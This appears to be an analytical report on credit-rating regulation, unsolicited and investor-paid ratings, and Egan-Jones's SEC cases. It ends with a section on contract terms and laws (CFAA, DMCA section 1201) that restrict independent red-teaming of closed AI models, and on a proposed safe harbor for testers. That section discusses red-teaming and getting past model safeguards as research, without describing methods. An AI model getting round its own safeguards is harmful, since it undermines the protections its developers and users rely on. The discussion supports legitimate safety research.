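The fine for a labelling breach is likely to be modest. It starts between €90,000 and €200,000, with large agencies at the upper end. ESMA adds 50% of the starting amount if the breach lasted more than six months and 120% if it revealed systemic weaknesses, so a large agency with both problems would owe €540,000. That is about 0.3% of the 2025 revenue of Moody's German subsidiary, which ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) puts at €185 million to €190 million. Publishing a rating based on inadequate information is a more serious offence, with a starting fine of €500,000 to €750,000. If an agency profited from a breach, the fine must at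 least equal the profit.

### American rules on payment

American disclosure focuses on who paid for a rating. SEC Rule 17g-7 requires a registered agency to publish a form with each rating that shows, among other things, whether the issuer or someone else paid for it. The American and EU rules can therefore describe the same rating differently, and an investor worried about pressure would want both descriptions. If a bank pays a bill for a rating it never requested, as Northern Trust did, the American form will show that the bank paid, but the rating is still unsolicited under the EU definition.

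SEC Rule 17g-6 also addresses coercion directly. It prohibits a rating agency from issuing, or threatening to issue, a rating that departs from its established methods because the issuer has not bought a rating. A violation would be difficult to prove because those methods leave room for judgment.

### Whether investors can use the label

If an agency always takes one notch off ratings based only on public information, investors can add the notch back once they can see which ratings these are. The same correction would work if the agency took off the notch to punish issuers, so investors could price the bonds properly without knowing the motive. But if the agency punished only a few issuers, investors who added a notch to every unsolicited rating would overrate the rest.

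To choose the right correction, investors would need to know how often issuers with labelled ratings default compared with paying issuers of the same grade. The regulation requires agencies to publish default rates by region, but not this comparison.

In a version of Gibert's selection theory without confidential assessments, strong borrowers always get a high grade and weak ones sometimes do, but only strong borrowers find a paid rating worth the fee. A high grade is therefore completely reliable only if the borrower paid for it.

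In this example, 100 strong borrowers repay 98% of the time and 100 weak ones repay 90% of the time. The agency rates 40 of each without a request, and gives high grades to all 40 of the strong borrowers and 16 of the 40 weak ones. The other 60 strong borrowers pay for their high grades. The table shows what lenders would pay for a promise of $100, ignoring interest and assuming they recover nothing after a default.

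| Borrower with a high grade | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the rating | $96.90 | $98.00 |
| Did not request the rating | $96.90 | $95.71 |

A strong borrower that already has a free high grade gains nothing by buying one if ratings are not labelled. Labels would make a paid rating worth another $2.29 for each $100 the borrower promises to repay. A rule meant to protect borrowers from pressure could therefore make paying more attractive, even though the agency is honest. Gibert's model does not let a borrower buy a rating after receiving an unsolicited one, though she notes that it might want to. Where weak borrowers use confidential assessments to avoid unsolicited ratings, as she suggests governments do, the label instead helps borrowers that did not pay.

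A label can also weaken a fair warning. A town whose published accounts show that it is running out of cash deserves a low grade, whatever its internal documents contain. If it refuses to meet the analysts, its treasurer can point to the label and dismiss the grade as uninformed. The agency can partly guard against this by explaining, in its statement on the quality of its information, that the public accounts were enough.

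An issuer that suspects retaliation cares more about the agency's motive than about price, and the label does not reveal motive. ESMA is better placed to investigate, because agencies must keep their internal and external communications about ratings for at least five years and hand them over on request. They must also give ESMA a yearly list of the fees they charge each client and the share of their ratings that is unsolicited. Records like these might have settled the Hannover Re dispute.

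### How markets react to labels

There is little evidence on whether labels change prices. Most of the companies in Behr and Güttler's study of share prices were Japanese, so investors could probably recognise the unsolicited ratings by S&P's "pi" mark. Share prices fell slightly, which suggests that investors did not ignore the marked ratings, but the study had no unmarked group for comparison.

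S&P's relabelling of several government ratings in 2011 offers a better test. A researcher could compare how interest rates on those governments' bonds changed after the announcement with how rates changed for governments that had the same grade and kept their status. If the grades did not change at the same time, the label could explain a difference between the groups. But Europe was in a debt crisis that year, which moved government borrowing costs far more than a label was likely to. Finding no difference would also be hard to interpret, since investors might already have known which governments paid.

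Tests over longer periods need reliable records. ESMA publishes ratings from all registered agencies on a central website, the European Rating Platform. In July 2026 it fined Moody's German subsidiary €2,145,000 for supplying incomplete and incorrect data (ESMA 2026). Moody's had found in April 2019 that 6,639 ratings and 87,483 rating actions, such as upgrades and downgrades, were missing from the platform. The errors ESMA describes did not affect the ratings on Moody's own website and do not include wrong labels for unsolicited ratings. Still, a researcher who relied on the platform to compare grades before and after a change in labelling could have missed some rating changes.

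## Egan-Jones and other raters paid by investors

An investor-paid agency sells its ratings to investors and collects nothing from the companies it rates, so it can't win a fee from a company by giving it a low rating. The best-known example is Egan-Jones, an American agency founded in 1995. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings tracked credit risk more closely once Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. This is the best evidence so far that an unsolicited rating can make another agency more careful. Egan-Jones has since moved into private ratings, which its clients request and outsiders seldom see. This raises the worry that an agency will give the investors who pay it the ratings they want.

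### What subscribers want from a rating

An investor-paid agency rates companies that interest its subscribers, such as a pension fund that wants opinions on bonds it owns or might buy. The agency studies the companies' public accounts and sends out its ratings, which are normally unsolicited because the companies haven't asked for them. Unlike the firms in Fulghieri and colleagues' model, these companies can't pay to avoid a bad rating, though they can offer the agency better information.

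However, subscribers have interests of their own. A fund about to buy a bond wants a low rating that pushes the price down, while a fund that already owns the bond wants a high one. Insurers often want high ratings even on bonds they have yet to buy, because regulators make them hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. If an insurer must hold $1 of capital for every $100 of investment-grade bonds and $5 for every $100 of junk, an upgrade out of junk frees $4 for every $100 of bonds. The ideal bond for such an insurer pays the interest of a risky loan but carries a safe rating.

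*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered higher yields, which would suit these insurers. The pattern is convincing only among bonds with the same starting grade, since high-yielding bonds usually start lower and have more room to rise. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny by the rated company's investors can counteract this. An agency with hundreds of subscribers who want different things should therefore be less prone to bias than one that depends on a few large insurers.

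### Early warnings and false alarms

Much of the case for investor-paid agencies is that they warn investors sooner. Egan-Jones (2026) claims to have warned about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the larger agencies did. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's more systematically with Rapid Ratings, another investor-paid agency. They found that Rapid Ratings downgraded defaulting bonds sooner and that investors who followed it could have avoided significant losses.

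A list of defaulted bonds leaves out warnings about bonds that didn't default. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bonds default in a year, and investors sell a bond whenever an agency warns them about it. Each default they avoid saves them $60. The table compares two hypothetical agencies.

| | Quick agency | Slow agency |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults it warns of in time | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 100 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
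| Share of warnings that prove right | 13% | 33% |
| Investors' net saving if a needless sale costs $2 | $700 | $560 |
| Investors' net saving if a needless sale costs $5 | $400 | $500 |

The quick agency always looks better if it is judged only on the bonds that defaulted. Investors benefit from following it only if a needless sale costs them less than $3.75. The cost will be higher for a fund whose rules force it to sell junk bonds, because the fund has to trade twice if the agency soon reverses the downgrade.

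*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. Egan-Jones changed its grades more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it also reversed its changes more often, which is some evidence of more false alarms. Reversals are only a rough guide to false alarms, because a reversal may reflect a real change in the company's fortunes, and an agency that wrongly cuts a grade may never restore it.

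Although Egan-Jones's ratings were more timely, Qin and Zhou found that S&P's were stricter and more accurate. Fitch's were more lenient than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. They conclude that neither way of paying for ratings produces better ones. Some earlier studies, including Jiang and co-authors (2012), had found investor-paid ratings both more accurate and more timely. Bonsall (2014) notes that investor-paid agencies lack the private information that issuers provide, which might help explain why S&P's ratings were more accurate.

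Issuer-paid agencies lag investor-paid agencies by less when researchers count changes of outlook as well as changes of grade. Investors still seem to take bad news from investor-paid agencies more seriously. Share prices fall further after their downgrades, and large institutions sell shares around those downgrades but show no clear reaction to downgrades by issuer-paid agencies.

Official recognition might also have made the larger agencies slower to change their ratings, because investors bound by ratings-based rules want them to be stable. Egan-Jones has been registered with the SEC since 2007, so researchers can compare its ratings from before and after registration. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016) found that recognition did not make investor-paid ratings less informative.

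### S&P's ratings after Egan-Jones arrived

Xia studied 588 companies that Egan-Jones began to cover between 1999 and 2011, comparing S&P's ratings of each company before and after that coverage began. The sample had about 12,000 observations, according to CFA Institute's digest of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014).

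He first measured how closely S&P's grades followed the estimated chance of default, which he calculated with the same kind of model that Zhao and colleagues used for Moody's. The connection was initially weak, but S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones arrived. For example, if a given rise in risk had previously moved S&P's average grade by a tenth of a notch, the same rise would now move it by about three-tenths.

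Xia also measured how the market reacted in the three days around each change in S&P's ratings. The reaction to downgrades was more negative once Egan-Jones covered the company, which suggests that downgrades contained more information for investors than before. The result for upgrades was not statistically significant. One would expect this difference if missing bad news hurts an agency's reputation more than missing good news.

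The main difficulty is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it added a company when subscribers began to worry about it, S&P's analysts may have been paying closer attention for the same reason. Comparing each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it removes lasting differences between companies, such as industry, but not the effect of a new cause for worry. A second problem is that Enron's collapse in 2001 put pressure on every agency to react faster. Because Egan-Jones began covering companies at different times, comparing those it already covered with those it did not yet cover helps with this problem.

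Xia used three approaches to show that Egan-Jones caused the change. In one result, S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. This makes discipline a more likely explanation, because if S&P had simply been copying Egan-Jones, or had become more alert everywhere, its ratings should also have changed where Egan-Jones was more favourable. But Egan-Jones may have given lower ratings to the companies whose S&P ratings were most out of date, and S&P might have corrected those anyway.

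Earlier research found that when Fitch expanded, ratings from S&P and Moody's became less informative and more favorable to issuers. Like S&P, Fitch was paid by issuers, so it could win S&P's customers by being lenient. Egan-Jones was paid by investors and did not compete for those customers. It threatened S&P mainly by issuing stricter ratings that could prove correct.

S&P's analysts may also have had better information. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that after Egan-Jones began to cover companies, their managers volunteered more bad news and overstated earnings less. The effect was stronger where issuer-paid ratings tended to be inflated and where managers had more reason to hide bad news. Coverage by S&P had no such effect. S&P's ratings could therefore have improved partly because companies were more open, and not only because S&P feared for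 its reputation. If so, the unsolicited ratings disciplined the companies as well as the rival agency.

China offers a better test of whether the choice of companies explains the effect. The China Bond Rating Company, which is partly investor-paid and partly run as a public utility, covers a random, representative sample of firms. Issuer-paid agencies were more likely to downgrade a firm that it also covered, and less likely to upgrade it, and their ratings became more informative. The improvement was similar whether the China Bond Rating Company's ratings were solicited or unsolicited. The result for unsolicited ratings is more useful because firms that request a rating do not enter the sample at random. It suggests that Egan-Jones's choice of companies does not fully explain S&P's response to its ratings.

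All of this can hold even if the second agency is no more accurate than the first. S&P can be the better forecaster on average, as Qin and Zhou found, and still give some ratings that a competitor's lower grade exposes as too high. Pressure from competitors may even be part of the reason S&P is more accurate.

### Whether bond prices reflect the second opinion

Egan-Jones can threaten S&P because investors pay attention to its ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher yields on corporate bonds when the issuer-paid rating was more favourable than the investor-paid one. Some companies with such ratings avoided the higher yields by borrowing from lenders that knew them well instead of selling bonds to the public.

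Strobl and Xia reached a less encouraging result, according to an abstract that Egan-Jones reproduces on its *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* page. S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did if the company had more short-term debt, a new chief executive or finance chief, or a smaller share of past bonds rated by S&P. Strobl and Xia treat these as signs that S&P's conflict of interest was severe. A company with a lot of short-term debt, for instance, will soon have to borrow again and may need more ratings. Yet these signs had no detectable connection with bond yields, so investors may not have known when S&P had most reason to be generous.

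The two findings are compatible. An investor can notice that Egan-Jones rates a bond lower than S&P does and ask for more interest without working out why S&P's grade is higher.

### Why it is hard to live on subscriptions

Ratings leak to investors who haven't paid, through bond prices or subscribers who pass them on. As a rating attracts more attention, it disciplines other agencies better, but investors have less reason to pay for it.

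*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid ratings are more accurate, which harms investors who do not buy them. Suppose an issuer-paid agency gives the same good grade to 100 bonds, of which 10 are bad. Subscribers to the investor-paid ratings know which ones are bad and buy half of the good ones. Other investors are left with 45 good bonds and all 10 bad ones, so 18% of their bonds are bad instead of 10%.

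A fund's incentive to subscribe is limited because it must pay the fee before it knows whether the ratings will reveal anything profitable, and it cannot get the money back. Other investors free-ride, while issuers and issuer-paid agencies adapt to the competition. Bongaerts finds that investor-paid ratings therefore never take over the market, and that they reduce welfare because two agencies do the same work. Xia's results give reason to doubt the welfare conclusion, since the second agency's work may be worth its cost if it improves the first agency's ratings.

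According to the SEC (2026), two small subscriber-paid agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, changed owners in 2010 and became Kroll (KBRA) and Morningstar's rating agency. Both then moved towards charging issuers so that they could compete with the large agencies in rating structured products.

### Private ratings for insurers and lenders

Egan-Jones found another source of income in 2014, when it began to issue private ratings, which typically go only to the client and a few other parties. By November 2025 it had rated more than 22,000 transactions, according to *Financial Times* articles that Scope Ratings, a competing agency, collected in its *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026). Many of these ratings are of private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. American insurance regulators put unrated loans in the riskiest of their six categories,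 so insurers have a strong reason to get their loans rated.

These ratings are solicited, though often not by the borrower. Egan-Jones's website lists clients such as banks and asset managers that are trying to raise capital, but the company says most of its business is for investors. Egan-Jones (2026) argues there are fewer conflicts when investors pay. A borrower cannot buy itself a better grade if an insurer is the customer, but the insurer wants a high grade too. An inflated grade benefits both sides of the loan, and the insurer's policyholders may lose.

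The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, compared private ratings with assessments by its own analysts in 2023. The private ratings averaged 2.7 notches higher, with a gap of 3 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating that year, 80% got a better grade and 4% got a worse one.

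Rating shopping by insurers could produce a gap even if every agency were honest. If two honest assessments each have errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the higher exceeds the lower by about 1.1 notches on average. The NAIC found a gap more than twice that size, which could come from larger errors, generous agencies or overly strict regulators' analysts. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC withdrew it in May 2025 for further editorial work. The study also gives no separate figure for Egan-Jones, so it can't show whether that agency was unusually generous.

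Critics of Egan-Jones have focused on its small staff. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reported that about 20 analysts graded more than 3,000 private credit investments in 2024. For 2025, *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports about 25 analysts and more than 3,200 ratings, or about 128 ratings per analyst, roughly one every two working days. Egan-Jones replied that its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal, excluding subscription ratings and routine monitoring. Both statements can be true if analysts work on several deals at once. If all 128 ratings were for new deals and the 13 days were working days, each analyst would be handling about seven deals at a time.

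The company also defended its accuracy by saying that in 2024 its public ratings were on average within 0.19 notches of another major agency's, for 1,170 issuers that both had rated. This is weak evidence about its private ratings, because anyone can compare public ratings, so an agency has good reason to keep them in line. An anonymous analyst at a competing agency told the *Financial Times* that borrowers rated BB by Egan-Jones or HR Ratings, another small agency, typically got between B- and CCC+ from the analyst's own agency, four or five notches lower. Egan-Jones says that defaults on its private ratings have been far lower than the grades would imply.

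The chief executive of Apollo, a large investment group, said that its insurer did not use Egan-Jones at all. KKR, another large investment group, said that less than 1% of its insurer's assets relied on Egan-Jones alone (Bloomberg's *KKR Says Its Insurer Global Atlantic Rarely Uses Egan-Jones* (2025)). In January 2026 Bermuda's financial regulator removed the agency from its list of recognised raters. These decisions show that Egan-Jones's reputation has suffered, perhaps because its ratings are poor or because the press and regulators were already scrutinising it.

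Egan-Jones once contradicted S&P's ratings, but other agencies cannot easily do the same to Egan-Jones when they don't know which loans it has rated or how it rated them.

### The SEC's cases against Egan-Jones

The SEC has acted against Egan-Jones several times, but never on the ground that it punished an issuer. The first case began in April 2012 and concerned the experience Egan-Jones claimed when it applied to register for ratings of asset-backed and government securities. It said it had rated such issuers since 1995, but the SEC (2013) found that it had issued no such ratings before applying. The SEC also found breaches of conflict-of-interest rules. Egan-Jones and its president, Sean Egan, settled in January 2013. The SEC revoked the firm's registration for both classes and allowed it to reapply after 18 months. Egan-Jones kept its registration for companies, banks and insurers.

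The second case concerned closeness to clients, which can be a problem even for an agency that takes no money from issuers. The SEC (2022) found that Egan had been involved in marketing to a client in 2019 while helping to decide its rating, and that sales considerations had influenced him. It also found that Egan-Jones had kept rating a client that supplied more than 10% of its revenue, which another part of Rule 17g-5 forbids. The agency agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, and neither it nor Egan admitted or denied the findings (Investment Executive's *SEC sanctions rating agency for conflicts*).

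SEC enforcement lawyers have since looked into whether commercial interests improperly influenced Egan-Jones's ratings, according to unnamed people familiar with the inquiry cited in Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025). Michael Brawer, a former chief risk officer, alleges that analysts were pressured to change ratings to win clients. He sued the company in 2024, claiming it fired him for trying to alert regulators. Egan-Jones denies his allegations, and Brawer has since started a competing agency (Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025)). Neither article reports any SEC charges resulting from the inquiry.

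In late 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption from the 10% rule because an insurer had requested an unusually large number of ratings. It called the request a one-off and argued that small agencies reach the limit more easily. An agency with $20 million of revenue, for example, reaches it with a single $2 million client. The SEC refused in March 2026. It had granted such exemptions to KBRA and Morningstar, but those agencies published their mortgage ratings, and other agencies had often rated the same deals. Egan-Jones's private ratings usually go only to the client, so the SEC thought the risk of undue influence might be greater.

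On the same day, the SEC (2026) opened proceedings on Egan-Jones' application to regain the two registrations it had lost in 2013. The SEC questioned whether the firm had adequate financial and managerial resources, when it had begun issuing the relevant ratings, and whether the supporting statements from investors were valid. It rejected the application on 12 August, ruling that it contained inaccurate information about the firm's work on asset-backed securities, according to Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*. Egan-Jones said it expected to address the SEC's concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected. In October it hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings to oversee its ratings (Jarvis (2026), in *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*).

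## Contracts and laws that restrict testing an AI model without consent

Moody's could rate Hannover Re from published financial statements without the company's consent. To test a closed AI model, which runs only on a company's own servers, outsiders need an account and must accept the company's terms to get one. Those terms often forbid attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and the company can close the account of a tester who breaks them. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a safe harbor, a promise by developers not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Researchers also sought an exemption from American copyright law that year. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, mainly because it found that contracts, rather than copyright law, were stopping them.

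### Why a tester needs an account

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. When a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, researchers can run the model on their own computers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so researchers must send questions to its servers and can see only the responses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern the keys that connect a customer's software to its models. Renting a model through another company doesn't necessarily avoid the developer's terms. Customers who use AI21 Labs' models on Bedrock, Amazon's model-rental service, also agree to AI21's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

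These restrictions affect which models outsiders test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that much independent testing has used Llama models, partly because nobody can close a researcher's account for testing a downloaded model. ("Red teaming" here means trying to provoke harmful or unwanted outputs to find flaws.) Researchers would rather test systems that millions of people already use, since flaws in those can do harm immediately, but many of those systems can't be downloaded.

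### What the terms forbid

Contract terms can restrict testing in at least four ways. The examples below come from OpenAI's consumer terms and the terms of Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

| Restriction | Example | Effect on a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | OpenAI forbids bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Cannot check whether safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them |
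| Automated access | OpenAI forbids extracting output by program | Cannot run a long automated test through the consumer service |
| Competing products | OpenAI forbids using output to develop competing models | Can publish a score, but cannot train a competing model on the answers |
| Benchmarking | Fireworks AI forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" | Cannot measure the service's performance |

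OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same three bans. None of them prevents a researcher from asking a model 1,000 exam questions through a permitted route and publishing the score, but a researcher who tests whether the same model can be prompted to help a fraudster is much more likely to break the terms.

The ban on competing models can also affect people who don't plan to compete. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make an exception for models that mainly sort or label data, provided the customer does not distribute them. A researcher could therefore use a model's answers to train a classifier that detects racist ones, but might not be allowed to share the classifier with another team that wanted to repeat the test.

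*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The terms differed substantially in strictness and specificity, and particularly complicated research in security, psychology and computational social science. A team putting the same questions to all five companies' models has to check its experiment against five contracts.

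### Bans on benchmarks, old and new

The Fireworks AI clause is known from ConductAtlas, a service that records changes in companies' terms. Its *Acceptable Use Restrictions* quotes the clause from a copy captured on 28 July 2026. ConductAtlas's summary, written by a language model, describes a ban on benchmarks run "for competitive purposes", but the clause forbids benchmarking without mentioning the purpose. On a plain reading, it would also cover a university that compared the speed of several hosts. The clause also forbids any use "to our detriment or disadvantage", which could describe the research for almost any bad review.

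A tester might argue that the clause protects only the hosting service and not the models that run on it. Someone who wanted to test a model with published weights could run it elsewhere. It is unclear how common such bans are. ConductAtlas found clauses in the same category on 250 of 343 platforms, but its category also includes unrelated limits, such as one on uses involving controlled substances.

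Database companies introduced similar bans decades ago. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle later barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and people in the industry still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Buyers comparing databases then have to rely on the sellers' own figures or run private tests.

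New York State challenged a ban of this kind in *People v. Network Associates* (2003). Network Associates, which made antivirus software, told customers they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It had used this ban against a magazine that criticised its firewall. A state court found the wording deceptive, partly because it referred to "rules and regulations" and could make customers think the law forbade publication. The court barred the company from using the wording, but it did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is void. A host that puts its ban plainly in the contract, as Fireworks AI does, has a better defence.

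The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a 2016 federal law, may be more useful to testers. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they bought. However, it does not protect companies, and a host could argue that the clause in its contract restricts how customers use the service, not what they publish.

Courts may have few chances to settle this. In July 2026 Fireworks AI began requiring individual arbitration for customers who do not opt out. OpenAI's consumer terms also require arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*. Arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions do not bind anyone in later cases, so a win for one tester would do little to help others.

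### Suspended accounts

A company that can close a tester's account rarely needs to sue. Fireworks AI may close an account with or without notice or cause, according to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*. If a university laboratory runs five projects through one account and only one tests safeguards, a suspension stops all five. Longpre and colleagues argue that the risk of suspension discourages many researchers from testing at all, or leads them to choose milder problems than the ones they think matter most.

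Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table shows some of their findings and the suspensions they knew of.

| Company | Research access program, at least in part | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeals process | Known suspension during public-interest research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
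| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often even though it had an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues describe only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney produced near-copies of existing images. The company suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

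Midjourney's terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You". The warning is aimed at infringers, but testing whether a model copies film stills requires generating some copies, so it may also deter testers who don't want to argue over whether their tests are infringement.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. Southen is a co-author of the paper, and Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other details to protect researchers' anonymity. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do this work. The account could overstate the problem because people with a grievance are more willing to talk, or understate it because researchers scared off by the terms were not there. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its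 rules.

Research access programs helped some testers. But applicants might get no reply, and many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the chances of getting access. A developer that chooses its own testers can favour lenient ones, much as an issuer can choose a lenient rating agency.

### Lawsuits over contracts and computer access

A developer could sue a tester for breach of contract, but it would normally have to prove a financial loss to win substantial damages. Answering a few thousand test questions that the tester had paid for would cost it little. Bad publicity might cause a larger loss, but American courts protect critical opinions, and Jefferson County lost on that ground when it sued Moody's. Legal fees can still ruin a researcher who has to pay them.

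The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties as well as allowing private lawsuits. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access, a tester could commit a crime by typing a question the terms forbid.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, which his department forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his reason was improper. The law applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

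*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), an earlier decision by a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., is closer to AI testing. Researchers wanted to test whether job websites' algorithms discriminated by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge decided that merely violating a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but it fits well with *Van Buren*.

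Testers with valid accounts who ask questions that the terms forbid therefore have a good defence, since they have only misused access they were given. Their position is weaker if the developer has closed their accounts and they return under other names, because the developer has shut them out altogether. The law is also less settled for testers who get past a technical safeguard, which a developer could compare to a locked door.

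In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it may not cover a test for racial bias because it defines such research as work on security flaws. Longpre and colleagues note that a developer has also alleged hacking in court. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI argued this in its defence and did not bring a claim under the CFAA.

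### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

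An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but researchers were unsure whether it covered tests for bias and other harmful outputs. Jonathan Weiss, who runs an IT consulting firm, petitioned for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council supported him and asked for broader wording. FedScoop's *Senate Democrat pushes for expansion to copyright act* reports that the Justice Department also backed protection for this research. Senator Mark Warner did too, provided it did not protect people who try to undermine watermarks and similar measures without clear signs of good faith.

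Opponents called the proposal too broad. Two organisations concerned with copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would cover any disc player with built-in AI. They and a group of copyright owners also argued that the researchers' contracts were the real obstacle.

The Register largely agreed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She narrowed the request to generative AI that people use as an online service, because the researchers had given no example of problems with models they ran themselves. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found it unlikely that the testing described came under section 1201, because it was not clear that typing questions into a chatbot gives someone access to a copyrighted program, even if the answers get past a safeguard.

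She also found that an exemption would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer closes a user's account because the user has been testing a chatbot for racial bias. An exemption would stop the developer from suing under section 1201, but the developer could still keep the account closed. The researchers had asked for an exemption covering work done "with the authorization" of a system's owner or operator, but a tester with the operator's permission would not need one.

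The Librarian of Congress followed the Register's advice in October 2024. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, had made a different recommendation.

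The refusal helped testers in one way, as the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests. If a developer sues a tester under section 1201, the tester can now point out that the Copyright Office, which is in charge of the exemptions, doubts that the law applies. But a court could disagree, so an exemption would have been safer.

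Researchers can try again in the next round. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (April 2026) reported that GitHub, a code-sharing website, was asking developers which issues to raise. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, and supporters of the new proposals have until 7 December to submit evidence. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

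### The safe harbor proposal

A developer can remove most of these risks itself, because it writes the contract and would usually be the one to sue. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make one promise about lawsuits and another about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the testing as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The developer could not protect testers from prosecution. This matters most for tests of image generators, because producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the reason.

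Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. Suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process, and the developer would restore accounts it had wrongly penalised.

In return, testers would have to respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the developer time to fix the flaws.

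That delay makes more sense for a method of defeating a safeguard, which criminals could copy, than for a low score on a test of factual accuracy, which nobody can exploit. If developers treated every bad result as a flaw to report, they would get 90 days' notice of criticism, whereas European rating agencies have to give issuers only one full working day.

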